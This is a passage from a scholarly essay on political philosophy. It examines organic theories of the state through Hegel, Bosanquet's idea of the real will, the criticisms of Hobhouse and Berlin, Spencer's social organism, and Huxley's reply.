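| Property | The state protects it (261). | Owners must risk it and may have to sacrifice it (324). |
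| Private judgement | Modern people rightly demand respect for it (261, Addition). | Citizens must be ready to sacrifice their opinions (324). |
| Life | A standing army deals with limited disputes (326). | Every citizen must be ready to risk it (324, 326). |

Hegel argues that people who think the state exists only to secure life and property cannot explain the duty to fight, because nobody can secure these things by sacrificing them. This is true of a single person, but some members of a population can secure the others' lives and property by sacrificing their own. Villagers who take turns in a fire crew each run some risk, but each is safer than if there were no crew. A villager may even go to certain death to save his neighbours without believing that the village has a life of its own. Hegel's argument is a problem for Hobbes, who bases the state on each subject's wish to stay alive,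 but much less of a problem for a liberal who thinks people have duties to one another.

However, Hegel values war for more than defence. He says that it preserves the ethical health of peoples, as the wind keeps the sea from going foul. According to the Addition to section 324, the parts of a community harden in a long peace, and for a body that means death. Here the good of the whole seems to outrank the good of its members, since a people may be healthier for a war in which many of them die. The argument from freedom does not support this. If a peaceful people becomes selfish or dull, its members may be living worse lives, but it is hard to see how killing some of them would make them free.

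Hegel does not advise governments to start wars unnecessarily. *Hegel's Homage to Kant's Perpetual Peace* (2009) attributes to him the view that war is not always wrong but must be limited in both quantity and quality. Even so, the protections in the middle column of the table depend on the judgement of whoever declares that the state is in danger. Hegel gives the decision on war and peace to the monarch alone, although he grants that a parliament has some influence through its control of money. He does so because whole nations can get carried away even more than their leaders. The English, he says, pressed for war under Pitt and later decided that it had been useless. A citizen who believes that the danger is imaginary must still fight.

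It is hard to see how a soldier who dies in this way remains an end as well as a means. Hegel replies that self-sacrifice is "the real existence of one's freedom", though he admits that the soldier is also a cog in a machine. His reply is believable for a volunteer who dies for a country he has helped to govern. It is much less believable for a conscript who thinks the war is wrong, because he must give up the private judgement that Hegel says distinguishes modern people from ancient ones.

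### The organism as a model

James (2019), in *Social Organisms*, argues that Hegel reached these demands by treating animals and states as two examples of the same structure, not by likening the state to an animal, whose parts exist to serve it. A system with this structure produces distinct parts that limit and sustain one another, so that the system keeps itself going. For instance, the heart can move blood around the body only because the nerves regulate it, and the nerves depend on the blood.

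In Hegel's state, the legislature weighs possible policies in light of what different social groups want, the crown chooses one, and the executive carries it out. In James's sense, a part of a system with distinct parts has a function if it helps maintain the system's organisation and that organisation maintains it in return. So the organism is a model of how constitutional powers depend on each other, not a premise for deducing what citizens owe. James thinks it is an open empirical question how far actual societies fit the model.

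James cites Michael Wolff, who wrote on Hegel's organicism in 1985, and Sally Sedgwick for the point that a state is more than an aggregate because its identity depends on its actively maintaining itself. This is a good argument that the state is a distinct whole. A parliament can still be the same parliament after a few elections have replaced all its members, whereas a pile of stones would not be the same pile if someone replaced every stone.

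If Wolff and James are right, Hegel never argues that because bodies may sacrifice their parts, states may sacrifice their members. This helps his defenders considerably, but it also limits what they can use the concept of an organism to justify. A dictator's secret police helps to maintain the regime, and the regime maintains it in return, so it has a function in James's sense. Hegel can object to it only by appealing to freedom. Similarly, a state's ability to maintain itself does not show that it deserves to last.

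The Addition to section 269 fits this reading badly. Hegel appeals there to the nature of an organism to show that no part of the state may become autonomous, which looks very much like using the organism as a premise. A point James makes could answer this objection. When the word "organism" entered philosophy in the late seventeenth century, it meant a kind of order that a plant or the whole cosmos could have. If Hegel means that the state literally has this kind of order, he is not arguing from an analogy.

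But then Hegel needs evidence that states require such order, and he mostly just claims that independent powers will fight until one wins. The branches of the United States government have been rivals for more than two centuries, and none has destroyed the others. Hegel might say that the branches depend on each other more than their rivalry suggests, since a president needs Congress for money and Congress needs a president to carry out its laws. That is a fair reply, but in making it he would concede that mutual restraint can be part of a healthy constitution.

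### Marx's objection

*The "Organism of the State" as an Image of Life* connects Hegel's picture of the state to the concept of the "Idea" in his *Science of Logic*, and treats that concept as basic to the method of the *Philosophy of Right*. The young Karl Marx had seen the same connection and thought it was what was wrong with the *Philosophy of Right*. He went through Hegel's theory of the state section by section in his 1843 *Critique of Hegel's Philosophy of Right*.

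Marx calls it "a great advance" to consider the state as an organism, because its powers then appear as living and rational differences. But he complains that Hegel describes the organism too abstractly to explain anything about politics. Hegel says that the organism is the Idea developing into its differences, and then that this organism is the constitution. Marx replies that the same description fits an animal equally well, and asks why Hegel does not conclude that "this organism is the solar system". To explain the political organism, Hegel would have to identify what distinguishes it from other organisms, and Marx sees no way to get from the general idea to the particular case. He thinks Hegel knew from ordinary experience that states have several powers and merely restated this in the vocabulary of his logic.

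However, Hegel distinguishes the state from an animal in the next section. The state "knows what it wills" and acts on purposes and laws that are present to consciousness, which no animal does. James develops this point by arguing that political life differs from life in general because it consists in forming, settling and carrying out a collective will, and that the three powers are the organs that do this.

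Marx objects that Hegel should have started that section with the mind that knows and wills. Hegel instead starts with an abstraction called "substantiality" and introduces the mind only at the end, as a description of that abstraction. Marx makes the same complaint about the family and civil society. He says they are the active forces that produce the state, but Hegel treats them as things that the Idea produces by dividing itself. A reader sympathetic to Hegel can answer much of this by reversing the order and starting with people who live in families and work for a living. These people need common decisions, and they develop institutions to make them.

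The details of Hegel's constitution are harder to defend. He leaves the judiciary out of his three powers because it does not correspond to "individuality", the third element in his logical scheme after universality and particularity. He argues on similar grounds that the final decision must belong to a hereditary monarch. But a republic with an elected president and a supreme court can also form a will and carry it out. Marx is right on this point that Hegel used his logic to settle questions he needed to answer by studying states.

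Marx also finds an "unresolved antinomy" in section 261, where Hegel describes the state both as an external power to which family and civil society are subordinate and as their own inner purpose. Hegel's solution is that citizens' duties match their rights. This works for the example Marx mentions, since a duty to respect other people's property goes with a right to one's own, but not for a conscript who dies in battle, because he can no longer enjoy the rights that were supposed to match his duty.

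## Bosanquet's claim that the state expresses each citizen's real will

### Rousseau's shirker

A man who pays a tax only because a bailiff is at his door does not seem free, and neither does Hegel's unwilling conscript. Hegel inherited this difficulty from Rousseau, who looked in *The Social Contract* for a form of association that would defend each member with the strength of all while letting each obey only himself.

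Rousseau answers that the members of a true community share a general will, which aims at their common good, so a law expressing it is each member's own. He adds that the whole body will compel anyone who refuses to obey the general will, which means only "that he will be forced to be free" (Bosanquet's translation in *The Philosophical Theory of the State*, 1899). Rousseau has in mind a shirker who thinks of what he owes the community as a gift, believes that the others would hardly miss it, and wants a citizen's rights without a subject's duties. Most people would agree that the others may make him contribute, but they would usually call this fairness rather than freedom.

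Rousseau calls the sum of private wants the "will of all". Bosanquet uses the silver mines of ancient Athens to illustrate how the will of all differs from the general will. Themistocles persuaded the assembly to spend the revenue on a fleet instead of dividing it among the citizens, and the fleet later fought at Salamis. If every Athenian had voted for his own share of the silver, the vote would have been unanimous but would not have expressed the general will.

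So we cannot discover the general will just by counting votes. Rousseau nevertheless hoped to find it in small assemblies, where citizens would vote without parties or representatives. Bosanquet thinks this was a mistake, because it made the result depend on the isolated private opinions that Rousseau distrusted. He prefers Rousseau's account of the legislator, a founder who must form a people's customs before they are fit to make laws for themselves. Bosanquet takes this figure to represent the long historical process that shapes institutions.

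### From the actual will to the real will

Bosanquet was a social reformer as well as a philosopher, and he wanted to show that government by force can be self-government.

1. What a person wants at a given moment, his actual will, is partial and often conflicts with other things he wants.
2. If he corrected it against everything else he wants, and against what other people want, he would arrive at his real will.
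3. The real will aims at a good that he shares with others, so it is the general will.
4. The institutions of his community, which the state maintains and adjusts, embody the general will more fully than the ideas in any one person's head.
5. So when the state compels him in the common interest, he is obeying only himself.

The easiest case for distinguishing actual from real will comes from John Stuart Mill. Mill allowed that we can stop a man from stepping on to an unsafe bridge without infringing his liberty, since he does not want to fall into the river. Bosanquet adds an example from June 1898, when spectators died at the launch of the warship *Albion*. He thought the disaster happened because nobody had used enough force to hold back an eager crowd.

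The man at the bridge is wrong about one fact, but Bosanquet thinks that our wants need correcting throughout, because we never have the whole of the life we wish to lead in view when we make a particular choice. He admits that after enough correction we would not recognise our own will, though every detail of it would follow from things we do want.

Bosanquet also claims that nobody can harmonise his own wants without harmonising them with other people's. One reason he gives is that a person who cares about his own future already aims at something beyond his present self. The thought and language that connect him with his future also connect him with other people, so Bosanquet sees no sharp line between caring about his future and caring about them. Another is that many wants have a lasting object only in shared life. Sexual passion soon passes, he says, but in a happy family it becomes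 an affection that a person can build a life on.

Bosanquet connects the real will to institutions by arguing that people can keep only a little in mind. No judge knows all the law, he points out, and no official has the whole purpose of his institution in mind as he works. People get by because they can draw on rules and customs that others worked out when thinking at their best. He therefore calls a community's habits and institutions "the standing interpretation of all the private wills which compose it". He uses "the state" to mean the entire system of institutions, from the family to the university, together with the power that adjusts them to each other and can use force.

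Bosanquet thinks comparing this system to an organism is inadequate. In a society, he says, the whole is present in each part through consciousness, which is not true of a plant or a mere organism. A sailor, for example, has some idea of what the ship is for, however narrow his own job.

### The shopkeeper and the sewer

Suppose a Victorian town decides to build sewers and charges every household a local tax of five pounds a year. A shopkeeper refuses to pay. His actual will is to keep his five pounds.

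But he also wants his children not to catch typhoid, and he wants customers, who have started to avoid his street because of the smell. He cannot build a sewer by himself. His neighbours are in the same position, and voluntary payments would probably raise too little money. Bosanquet would say that once the man has put all this together, he will find that he wants a sewer and a rule that makes everybody pay for it, which is what the town's rating system does. Bosanquet himself says that however reasonable and popular the purpose of a tax, only compulsion can make it general and fair.

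On Bosanquet's view, then, the bailiff who seizes some of the shopkeeper's stock is enforcing what the shopkeeper really wants against what he happens to want at the time. This is much more plausible than it sounds, because many people vote for taxes that they would try to avoid if payment were voluntary, and they do not feel enslaved when they have to pay.

Bosanquet starts from the claim of dependence, since he thinks that a person's wants take shape and can be satisfied only in a society. He then adopts the claim of a distinct whole by crediting the community with a common self, and he ends close to the claim of priority in authority. He does not assert the claim of priority in value. He says it is a contradiction in terms to treat either the individual or society as a means to the other, since the two flourish and decline together.

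### Whether a corrected will is still mine

The liberal sociologist L. T. Hobhouse attacked this argument at almost every step in *The Metaphysical Theory of the State* (1918), which began as lectures in London in the autumn of 1917. In the dedication, to a son in the air force, he describes making notes on Hegel in a garden while German aircraft bombed the city, and says he had just watched the result of "a false and wicked doctrine". The war helps to explain his tone, but his main arguments do not depend on it.

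Hobhouse begins with the paradox that my real will may be something I have never willed and would not recognise. He replies that a mistaken choice is as real as the want it fails to satisfy. If you show me a consequence I had not foreseen, I may well choose differently, but I am then choosing a different act with a different will. So if the shopkeeper read a doctor's report on typhoid and then paid gladly, we would learn only what he wanted after reading it.

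This is too strict for the man at the bridge. He already wants to stay out of the river and lacks only a piece of information, so it is natural to say that he does not really want to cross. Hobhouse accepts something like this, since he contrasts a person's permanent character with what the person does in a moment of excitement. When a correction only tells someone how to get what he already wants, Bosanquet can reasonably claim that the corrected will is his own.

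But many of the corrections in Bosanquet's second step change what a person aims at. Hobhouse imagines showing an ordinary man, John Jones, the harmonious life that reason recommends. Jones may complain that it leaves no room for his appetites or for his wish to get the better of other people. If we point out that these desires conflict, he may answer, "Consistency be hanged!" To win him over, we would have to change his feelings as well as his opinions. Hobhouse does not deny that Jones could change in this way, but says he would then be a different man. He adds that the will Bosanquet calls real is an ideal that even the best people never fully reach.

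Hobhouse observes that a person's deepest passion or most fervent conscience can also clash with his public duty. Bosanquet's talk of trivial moods wrongly suggests that the conflict is always between a passing mood and a lasting interest. If the shopkeeper were a Quaker and the rate funded a war, his refusal to pay might express his most settled conviction.

The shirker is an even harder case for Bosanquet. Suppose the shopkeeper has thought it through and would like everyone except himself to pay. His wish is consistent, because the town can build the sewer without his five pounds. Not everyone could be exempt, but he wants an exemption only for himself. Fairness is a good reason to make him pay, but he may not want to be fair, even on reflection. Hobhouse sees that the move from a will in harmony with itself to a will in harmony with others begs the main question of ethics, but he grants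 it for the sake of argument. He could have pressed the objection much harder, since without this move the real will need not be the general will.

Panagakou (2001), in *Self-Transcendence and the Dialectic of the Finite-Infinite*, replies that Hobhouse used "real" to mean whatever actually exists, and so missed Bosanquet's distinction. She reports that Peter Nicholson made a similar point in *The Political Philosophy of the British Idealists* (1990), where he argued that Hobhouse misjudged the general will because he did not understand Bosanquet's vocabulary for it.

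Bosanquet says that the real will is rooted in our wills as the claim to be true is rooted in our assertions, whether or not we recognise it. Anyone who asserts something is committed to its truth, and on this view anyone who wants something is committed to wanting what would satisfy him as a whole. A shopkeeper can therefore be committed to paying for a sewer without having a secret wish to pay that he could find by looking inward. This is a much better idea than the one Hobhouse attacks. But the shopkeeper's wants can commit him to paying without his having agreed to pay, just as a man who wrongly says that a bridge is safe has not thereby said that it is unsafe.

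Dimova-Cookson, in *Welfarist and Moral Justifications of the Strong State*, answers the charge about a changed person more directly. She thinks Hobhouse makes the change sound as rare as a religious conversion, when Bosanquet meant something ordinary, such as doing one's duty because one believes it is good rather than from fear of punishment. She adds that Hobhouse could hardly object to such a change, since his own *Liberalism* bases liberty on the growth of personality. But she credits him with noticing a tension that Bosanquet missed, between the common good and deep personal commitments, and she accepts that Bosanquet's approach would suppress some of these commitments.

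Her reply makes the real will a more realistic ideal, but it does not show that someone who has yet to change already has that will. Perhaps most shopkeepers could come to pay their rates from a sense of duty, but this one had not done so when the bailiff came. Hobhouse's charge therefore succeeds wherever correcting a person's will would give him new ends, though it fails where he is merely misinformed.

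### Many wills with one object

Suppose the shopkeeper and all his neighbours have reflected as Bosanquet would like, and they all want the sewer. Bosanquet would say that they share a common self, and that the idea of a man as one among others begins to break down. Hobhouse replies that this confuses being alike with being one. The townspeople want the same sewer, but each still has his own will. Similarly, when two people smell the same rose, each has a separate experience of it, and a father whose child has toothache feels pity or anxiety, not toothache. Each person is a continuous thread of memory, expectation and feeling, and no such thread joins him to anyone else, however similar they may be.

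Bosanquet had tried to play down this distinction. He asks how the relation between a man and his gardener differs from the relation between the same two abilities in a man who does his own gardening. The first man has to put his instructions into words, but the second may well do the same when reminding himself to prune the roses. In a later book, which Hobhouse quotes in a note, Bosanquet concedes "the formal distinctness of selves", meaning that nobody can have another person's immediate experience. But he insists that, apart from bodily feeling, everything that unites me with my past self could also unite me with other people. Ideas and purposes can pass between people, and someone else may be closer to me in these respects than my past self is.

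Bosanquet's argument has some force. A woman of forty may have more in common with her sister than with herself at six, and if we care about people's characters and projects, the boundary between one person and the next may matter less than we usually suppose. But he makes an exception for bodily feeling, which is a very large exception in a theory of coercion because people are often coerced through physical pain or the threat of it.

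Hobhouse explains that we usually force people by threatening them with something painful, which they will feel and we will not, rather than by moving their limbs. Rulers can therefore be indifferent to the penalties they impose, and Hobhouse expects punishments to be milder where everyone is equally exposed to them. Someone who masters his own temptation, by contrast, bears the loss of whatever he gives up. In a plain sense, then, the shopkeeper is not forcing himself, because he loses his stock while the councillors who sent the bailiff lose nothing.

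Bosanquet needs the common self to solve Rousseau's puzzle, so Hobhouse's objection to it stands. Bosanquet does say that the common life and will belong either to society as such or to individuals in society as such, and that it makes no difference which way we put it. If he means only individuals, the general will is whatever they would all want on reflection, which is a respectable idea that doesn't require a common self. But then other people are forcing the shopkeeper to contribute to something he has reason to want, and he is no longer obeying only himself.

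Hobhouse accepts that a group can be a distinct whole. He describes a family as a true individual of a higher order, because its members affect each other so closely that it behaves for many purposes as a single thing. He denies only that such a whole is a larger self in which its members are the same person.

### Berlin on the larger self

Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known warning about arguments like Bosanquet's in his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". He distinguishes negative liberty, which is freedom from interference by others, from positive liberty, which is being one's own master. Berlin sees nothing sinister in wanting to be one's own master, but he warns that people who talk this way are inclined to divide a person into a higher, reasoning self and a lower, impulsive one. They may then identify the higher self with something larger, such as a church, a nation, a class or a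 state. When this larger body coerces someone, they can say that it is giving him what he truly wants.

Berlin accepts that we may sometimes coerce people for the sake of a goal, such as justice or public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were better informed. He objects to the further claim that this is not coercion because their true selves have agreed to it. If the town council admits that it is overriding the shopkeeper's wishes, it must give him a reason, which he can dispute, whereas a council that claims to be carrying out his wishes can treat his protests as a symptom of his confusion.

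Hobhouse had said much of this forty years earlier. He warned that if force never interferes with a person's real will, there is no part of his life that the state must leave alone. Dimova-Cookson counts him among Berlin's forerunners for this reason. Berlin extended Hobhouse's objection beyond the state, because a party or a church can claim to speak for someone's true self just as easily.

Berlin adds to Hobhouse's criticism by rejecting the belief that all genuine goods must fit together. Hobhouse thought that we can conceive of a perfectly harmonious will, and of many such wills in harmony with one another. He denied only that anybody has one. Berlin thinks that some goods exclude others and that reflection cannot remove the conflict. A doctor may be unable both to devote her life to a fever hospital and to bring up her own children. Even if she chooses wisely, she will lose something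 of real value.

If Berlin is right about this, a person whose wants have been corrected may still have several consistent lives open to him, with no fact about which he really wants. The same is true of a town. Suppose it can afford either a sewer or a school this year. Two fully informed, public-spirited citizens might still disagree, because one gives more weight to health and the other to learning. The council may be entitled to settle the matter by a vote, but it cannot truthfully tell the losing side that they really wanted the result.

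Bosanquet does not expect everyone to lead the same life. He says that no one could have been both Plato and Aristotle, or both a Spartan and an Athenian, and that it takes many people to develop all the capacities of human nature. This answers the complaint that a general will must make people uniform, but not Berlin's objection. Bosanquet assumes that these different lives contribute to a single whole, and Berlin doubts that they always do. Berlin's objection counts against Bosanquet's second step even if Hobhouse is entirely wrong about changed persons and separate selves.

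### The state in general and the state outside the door

A citizen who accepted everything so far could still ask whether his own government expresses the general will. Hobhouse complains that Bosanquet gives two incompatible accounts of the state. In one, it is the whole of social life, constantly criticising and improving itself, and in the other it is an organisation that uses force. Bosanquet relies on the grander account to explain what citizens owe the state, so their duty seems almost unlimited. He then uses the narrower one to explain what the state owes them, and says that force is too clumsy to do much for anybody.

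Hobhouse also denies that actual institutions are anyone's considered will. He thinks most of them grew piecemeal out of struggles between classes, churches and races, and often reflect who won. He gives the example of enclosure, in which English landowners took over land that villagers had farmed or used in common. The peasants did not want this but put up with it because they could not have rebelled successfully. Telling them that the outcome expressed their private wills would, he says, add insult to injury. Similarly, if the council charged the whole town for sewers but laid them only in the streets where councillors lived, the shopkeeper could agree with Bosanquet about sewers in general and still have good reason to refuse to pay.

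Bosanquet says that every set of institutions embodies the real will imperfectly, that we can always ask whether a system is what it pretends to be, and that rebellion may be a duty. Sweet (1995), in *Liberalism, Bosanquet and the Theory of the State*, defends him against the charge, also made by G. D. H. Cole and Stefan Collini, that he confused existing states with an ideal one. According to Sweet, Bosanquet was giving a general account of what a state is, as a physiologist describes the human body without describing a perfect body or any particular patient's.

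This is a good answer to the charge that Bosanquet describes a utopia. But a physiologist can explain what kidneys do without knowing whether a particular patient's kidneys are working. Bosanquet's account may likewise tell us what states are for, but it gives a citizen no reason to presume that his own state serves that purpose well. He needs to find that out before deciding whether to obey.

According to Sweet, Bosanquet expects institutions to move towards consistency, so a government that ignored the common good would eventually have to respond or would fall. That would have been little help to the villagers, most of whom never got their land back. Bosanquet also holds that citizens have a duty to rebel if the state's defect outweighs the whole value of social order. Sweet remarks that one might doubt whether people in that situation had ever had a state. This remark unintentionally supports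 Hobhouse. If a bad enough state does not count as a state, no counterexample can refute the claim that the state expresses its citizens' real will, but the claim no longer helps citizens decide what to do about the officials who actually govern them.

It is also unclear why the general will should belong to the state rather than to some other body. Hobhouse points out that churches, sciences and markets cross national borders, and that groups within a state often have a clearer common purpose than the state does. Dimova-Cookson finds Bosanquet's fullest reply in a 1917 essay, where he argues that the state is the largest community whose members have enough experience in common to form a general will, and that it must be the final judge of disputes between them. The need for a final judge is a strong argument for having a state, but it is Hobbes's argument as much as Bosanquet's, since people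 with no common purposes also need such a judge, perhaps more than anyone else.

### What force cannot do

Bosanquet draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Hobhouse, who understandably worries that nothing would be safe from a state that acts for everyone's real self. The state's special means is force, which can secure only outward acts and whatever intention people need to perform them. Force cannot make anyone act from a good motive, and an act done out of fear loses its direct value as part of a good life. Bosanquet therefore calls promoting morality by force "an absolute self-contradiction". He reports that when someone urged that compulsory religion is better than no religion, the reply was that there is no difference.

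Bosanquet concludes, following Kant and the Oxford philosopher T. H. Green, that the state should use force only to remove hindrances to a good life. It may require parents to educate their children, and it may take over the sale of alcohol to reduce drunkenness. But he opposes any general guarantee of work or housing. He thinks a better house will improve a family's life only if they were already struggling towards a better life and the bad house was holding them back.

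Sweet finds three conditions for coercion in these passages. An obstacle must be causing some important capacity to go to waste, removing the obstacle must free more character and intelligence than the coercion restrains, and doing the required act from any motive must be better than not doing it. The sewer rate easily meets all three, because typhoid wastes a great many lives, five pounds is a small price, and a sewer works equally well whether or not people paid for it willingly.

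These limits refute part of Hobhouse's case. He says that in Bosanquet's theory the state is an end and people's lives are mere means to it. Panagakou, in *The Philosophical Theory of the State*, an essay that shares its main title with Bosanquet's book, replies that Bosanquet gives the state and the individual the same end, the best life, and leaves people to discover by reason what that life is. Bosanquet's text supports her. Hobhouse also complained that Bosanquet's state would do too little for its members and, as Sweet notes, thought him too individualist in this respect. Bosanquet would not let the state guarantee people jobs, so he is unlikely to have wanted it to be all-powerful.

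However, Bosanquet limits the state because force cannot achieve certain things, not because citizens have any claim against it. He says that our average nature is instrumental to our fuller self and "has no rights against it". Such limits protect people well in matters like religion, where an outward act is worth little without the right motive, but much less where the outward act is all the state requires. A treasury can spend a grudging taxpayer's money, and an army can use a conscript who marches and shoots without believing in the war. Hobhouse would also let the state conscript such a man if the nation's freedom depended on it, but he thinks it absurd to tell him that conscription makes him more free.

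## Society as a living body, and whether it can feel

Bosanquet argued that several people can share one self, but he made an exception for bodily feeling. Almost forty years earlier, Herbert Spencer had used feeling to argue that the state exists for its citizens, not the citizens for the state. Spencer was a philosopher of evolution who wanted governments to do little more than keep the peace and enforce contracts. He also believed a society is an organism, and he defended the comparison with far more biology than Plato or John of Salisbury had available.

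### Four likenesses and four differences

Spencer, in *The Social Organism* (1860), starts from the saying that constitutions "are not made, but grow". No ruler ordered Lancashire to spin cotton or Staffordshire to make pottery. People looked for ways to earn a living, and the division of labour that feeds and clothes everybody slowly developed. Spencer thinks laws grow too, because a decree that does not suit a people's character soon lapses, as Cromwell's reforms did after his death. He therefore faults Plato and Hobbes for comparing the state to a body while supposing that somebody built it like a machine. He also sees no reason why the state should resemble the human body in particular.

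He finds four likenesses between societies and living bodies.

1. They begin small and grow, in some cases to ten thousand times their original size.
2. They begin with hardly any structure and become more complex as they grow.
3. Their parts come to depend on one another, until no part could live without the activity of the rest.
4. The whole outlives its parts. Cells and citizens die and others replace them, while the animal or the society carries on.

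Spencer says that only organisms and societies have these features, and that the most advanced of each have them most fully. A simple creature or a small tribe can split in two without much harm, but when a large nation loses a major industry, the rest of the nation suffers serious trouble.

He also lists four differences and tries to make each of them look smaller.

| Difference | How Spencer narrows it |
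|---|---|
| A society has no fixed outward shape. | Many plants and some simple animals have none either. |
| Its members live apart from one another, while a body is continuous. | In some simple organisms, living cells lie scattered through a jelly. Crops and livestock fill the space between people in a similar way. |
| Its members move about. | People travel, but farms and factories stay where they are, and someone else takes over when a worker leaves. |
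| All its members can feel, while in an animal only one special tissue can. | The simplest animals have some sensitivity in every part, and people do not all feel equally. |

He admits that the last of these remains "a tolerably decided contrast". His attempt to soften it is poor, since he simply asserts that labourers feel less than educated people do.

Spencer argues in *Principles of Sociology* (first volume 1876) that a society is a thing in its own right, and not just a name for a number of individuals, because the relations between its parts last. He is answering a sceptic who compares a nation to a lecturer's audience, which vanishes when people go home. Bricks and timber become a house once a builder joins them in a fixed way, and the relations between a nation's trades and offices last for centuries. A firm may keep its founder's name, its premises and its customers after every person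 in it has changed.

Spencer also answers the objection that people, unlike cells, do not touch. He argues that language lets distant members of a society work together, as nerves do for the parts of an animal. A body also somewhat resembles a nation, because its cells have some life of their own. White blood cells crawl and feed as amoebae do, and the cells that line the windpipe keep waving their tiny hairs for some time after an anatomist detaches them. Spencer therefore fully accepts that a society is a distinct whole, with a life quite unlike the lives of the members who produce it.

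### The argument from feeling

Spencer concludes from the fourth difference that society should serve its citizens, rather than citizens serving society.

1. A thing has a welfare that matters for its own sake only if it can be happy or miserable.
2. An animal as a whole can be happy or miserable, and its separate parts cannot. So its parts rightly serve the whole.
3. In a society each member can be happy or miserable, but the whole cannot, because it has "no corporate consciousness".
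4. So the members do not exist for the benefit of the society. It exists for theirs.

Spencer calls this "an everlasting reason" against sacrificing citizens to some supposed benefit of the state. In the later book he adds that the claims of the body politic are nothing in themselves and count only as far as they embody the claims of individuals. Unusually, he accepts the claims of dependence and of a distinct whole but uses the facts about bodies to deny the claim of priority in value.

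He takes the first step more or less for granted. Hegel would have rejected it, because he valued the state for the freedom people have in it, not for any pleasure it might feel. So would someone who thinks an ancient forest matters even if nothing in it is conscious. But many people who disagree about much else accept something like it, and the argument has force for them.

The conclusion protects citizens less than Spencer suggests. It rules out sacrificing a person for the state's own sake, but not for the sake of other people. Suppose a town could prevent a deadly riot by hanging an innocent stranger. The magistrates could justify the hanging by pointing to the townspeople it would save, all of whom can feel, without appealing to the good of the town as a separate being. John of Salisbury left the same gap when he wrote of killing one member for the soundness of "all".

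Protecting the stranger requires a further principle about what people may do to one another, and Spencer had one. Offer (2019) explains in *Social Solidarity and Herbert Spencer* that Spencer thought the main duty of government was to secure equal liberty for everyone. That principle would forbid the hanging, but it is not derived from the comparison with an organism or from the differences between a society and an animal.

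Offer also corrects the common view that Spencer thought people were selfish and separate. Spencer expected sympathy to grow as people lived together, and he wrote that each person can develop a "social self-consciousness", meaning an awareness of the society he belongs to. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim criticised him for reducing social life to the natures of individuals, and himself wrote of a collective consciousness. Yet Durkheim granted that everything in social life is in the minds of individuals. Spencer denied only that there is a further subject, beyond these individuals, that enjoys or suffers anything. A people can share beliefs and loyalties, and each member can know that the others share them, without such a subject existing.

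Spencer is more confident that a society cannot feel than his reasons justify. He explains that the cells of a higher animal stay in place for generations, so some can specialise in feeling while the others lose it. People move about, and manual workers need their feelings to do their work properly, so no class could become the only one that feels. He infers that there is "no social sensorium", or central organ of feeling. This explains well why feeling does not gather in one class, but a society might have experiences in addition to those of its members. To rule that out, Spencer would have to show that a whole cannot feel unless most of its parts have stopped feeling. He also says that language can replace nerves in coordinating a society, but he does not explain why it could not also replace them in producing feeling.

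Some of Spencer's successors thought the matter less settled. The chapter *Social Consciousness*, from *The Psychic Factors of Civilization* (1893) by the American sociologist Lester Ward, describes the mental centre of society as still a chaos of undifferentiated elements. Ward blames this on a lack of integration, which leaves mankind broken up into many more or less independent societies. He may have meant a society's ability to think and plan more than its ability to feel. But if a society lacks consciousness only because its parts are poorly connected, Spencer's everlasting reason might no longer hold once they are better connected.

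### Lilienfeld, Schäffle and Worms

Three writers on the Continent took the comparison further than Spencer and drew different political lessons from it.

Paul von Lilienfeld governed Courland, a Baltic province of the Russian Empire. In a five-volume work that began appearing in 1873, he insisted that society is literally an organism and individuals are its cells. He thought people together make up only the nervous system, and the wealth they produce is the substance between the cells. Ward asked whether any animal consists only of nerves and the material between them. Lilienfeld's view of the state was close to Spencer's. He favoured free competition, with laws to keep business honest, and regarded war as a natural result of population growth.

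Albert Schäffle, a German economist who served briefly as an Austrian minister, began publishing *Bau und Leben des socialen Körpers* ("Structure and Life of the Social Body") in 1875. He described social tissues and organs at great length but treated the bond between people as mental, formed by ideas and symbols. He saw the state as the organ that unites a society's will and directs its common affairs, a much larger role than Lilienfeld gave it. He supported compulsory insurance for workers but opposed the social democrats.

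René Worms, who founded the International Institute of Sociology in Paris in 1893, also regarded individuals as the cells of society. He used the comparison mainly against the theory of a social contract, arguing that people never needed to form an association because they are born into one. He thought modern societies had carried individualism too far, and hoped that once people saw how much they owed to society, the conflict between liberty and solidarity would fade. But people can agree that they owe society a great deal and still disagree about what it may ask of them in return.

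Lilienfeld compared society to a living body while defending free competition, Schäffle while defending social insurance, and Worms while defending a middle course. The English liberal J. A. Hobson later used the comparison to argue for social reform. Each man seems to have brought his own politics to it. A government that calls crime a disorder of the social nervous system must still decide whether to build prisons or schools. The American sociologist Franklin Giddings made a related complaint about Lilienfeld's book on social disease. He found it learned and often wise, but said that Lilienfeld could have put everything in it better in plainer language.

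### Huxley's despotic brain

The biologist T. H. Huxley, a friend of Spencer's, thought that the comparison of society to a living body counted against Spencer's own politics. *Administrative Nihilism* (Huxley, 1871) defends the new law that provided elementary schools in England. The law's opponents also objected to compulsory vaccination and sanitary laws, because they believed the state should only protect people from aggression. Huxley first replies that this principle allows more than they suppose. He argues that a neighbour whose drains expose him to typhoid restricts his freedom as much as a man who threatens him with a pistol.

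Huxley then turns to Spencer's comparison of Parliament to the brain. He argues that the body would collapse if each muscle denied the nervous system's right to interfere with it, except to stop it from hindering another muscle. The brain thinks and acts for the body and rules its parts "with a rod of iron". Huxley jokes that even blood corpuscles cannot hold a public meeting without a charge of "congestion" and a call for the lancet. If the comparison is any guide to how we should govern ourselves, it favours far more government than Britain had, and more than Huxley wanted.

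For that reason Huxley declines to use the comparison with a body. He thinks a society differs from a body because it depends on an agreement, stated or implied, in which each member gives up some freedom for the advantages of living with others. He thinks a molecule is a better model, because its atoms keep their own powers while combined, and the molecule breaks up if they resume their freedom. But Huxley defines agreement so broadly that he says a slave who works to avoid a flogging has made a contract with his owner, and so has a traveller who hands his purse to a highwayman. If those are agreements, basing society on agreement gives its members very little protection.

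Spencer replied in the *Fortnightly Review* that December. He protested that he was no anarchist and wanted the state to administer justice more thoroughly than it did. He then distinguished two systems of organs. The brain must command the limbs because an animal has to react quickly to prey and enemies, and a government must likewise command its army. But the stomach and heart work largely under their own local nerves, even during sleep. Spencer likened trade to digestion, since Liverpool goes on importing and Manchester goes on manufacturing while ministers are away shooting grouse. He thought trade needed government only to stop people from harming each other and to enforce contracts. He compared enforcing contracts to ensuring that a hard-working organ receives more blood.

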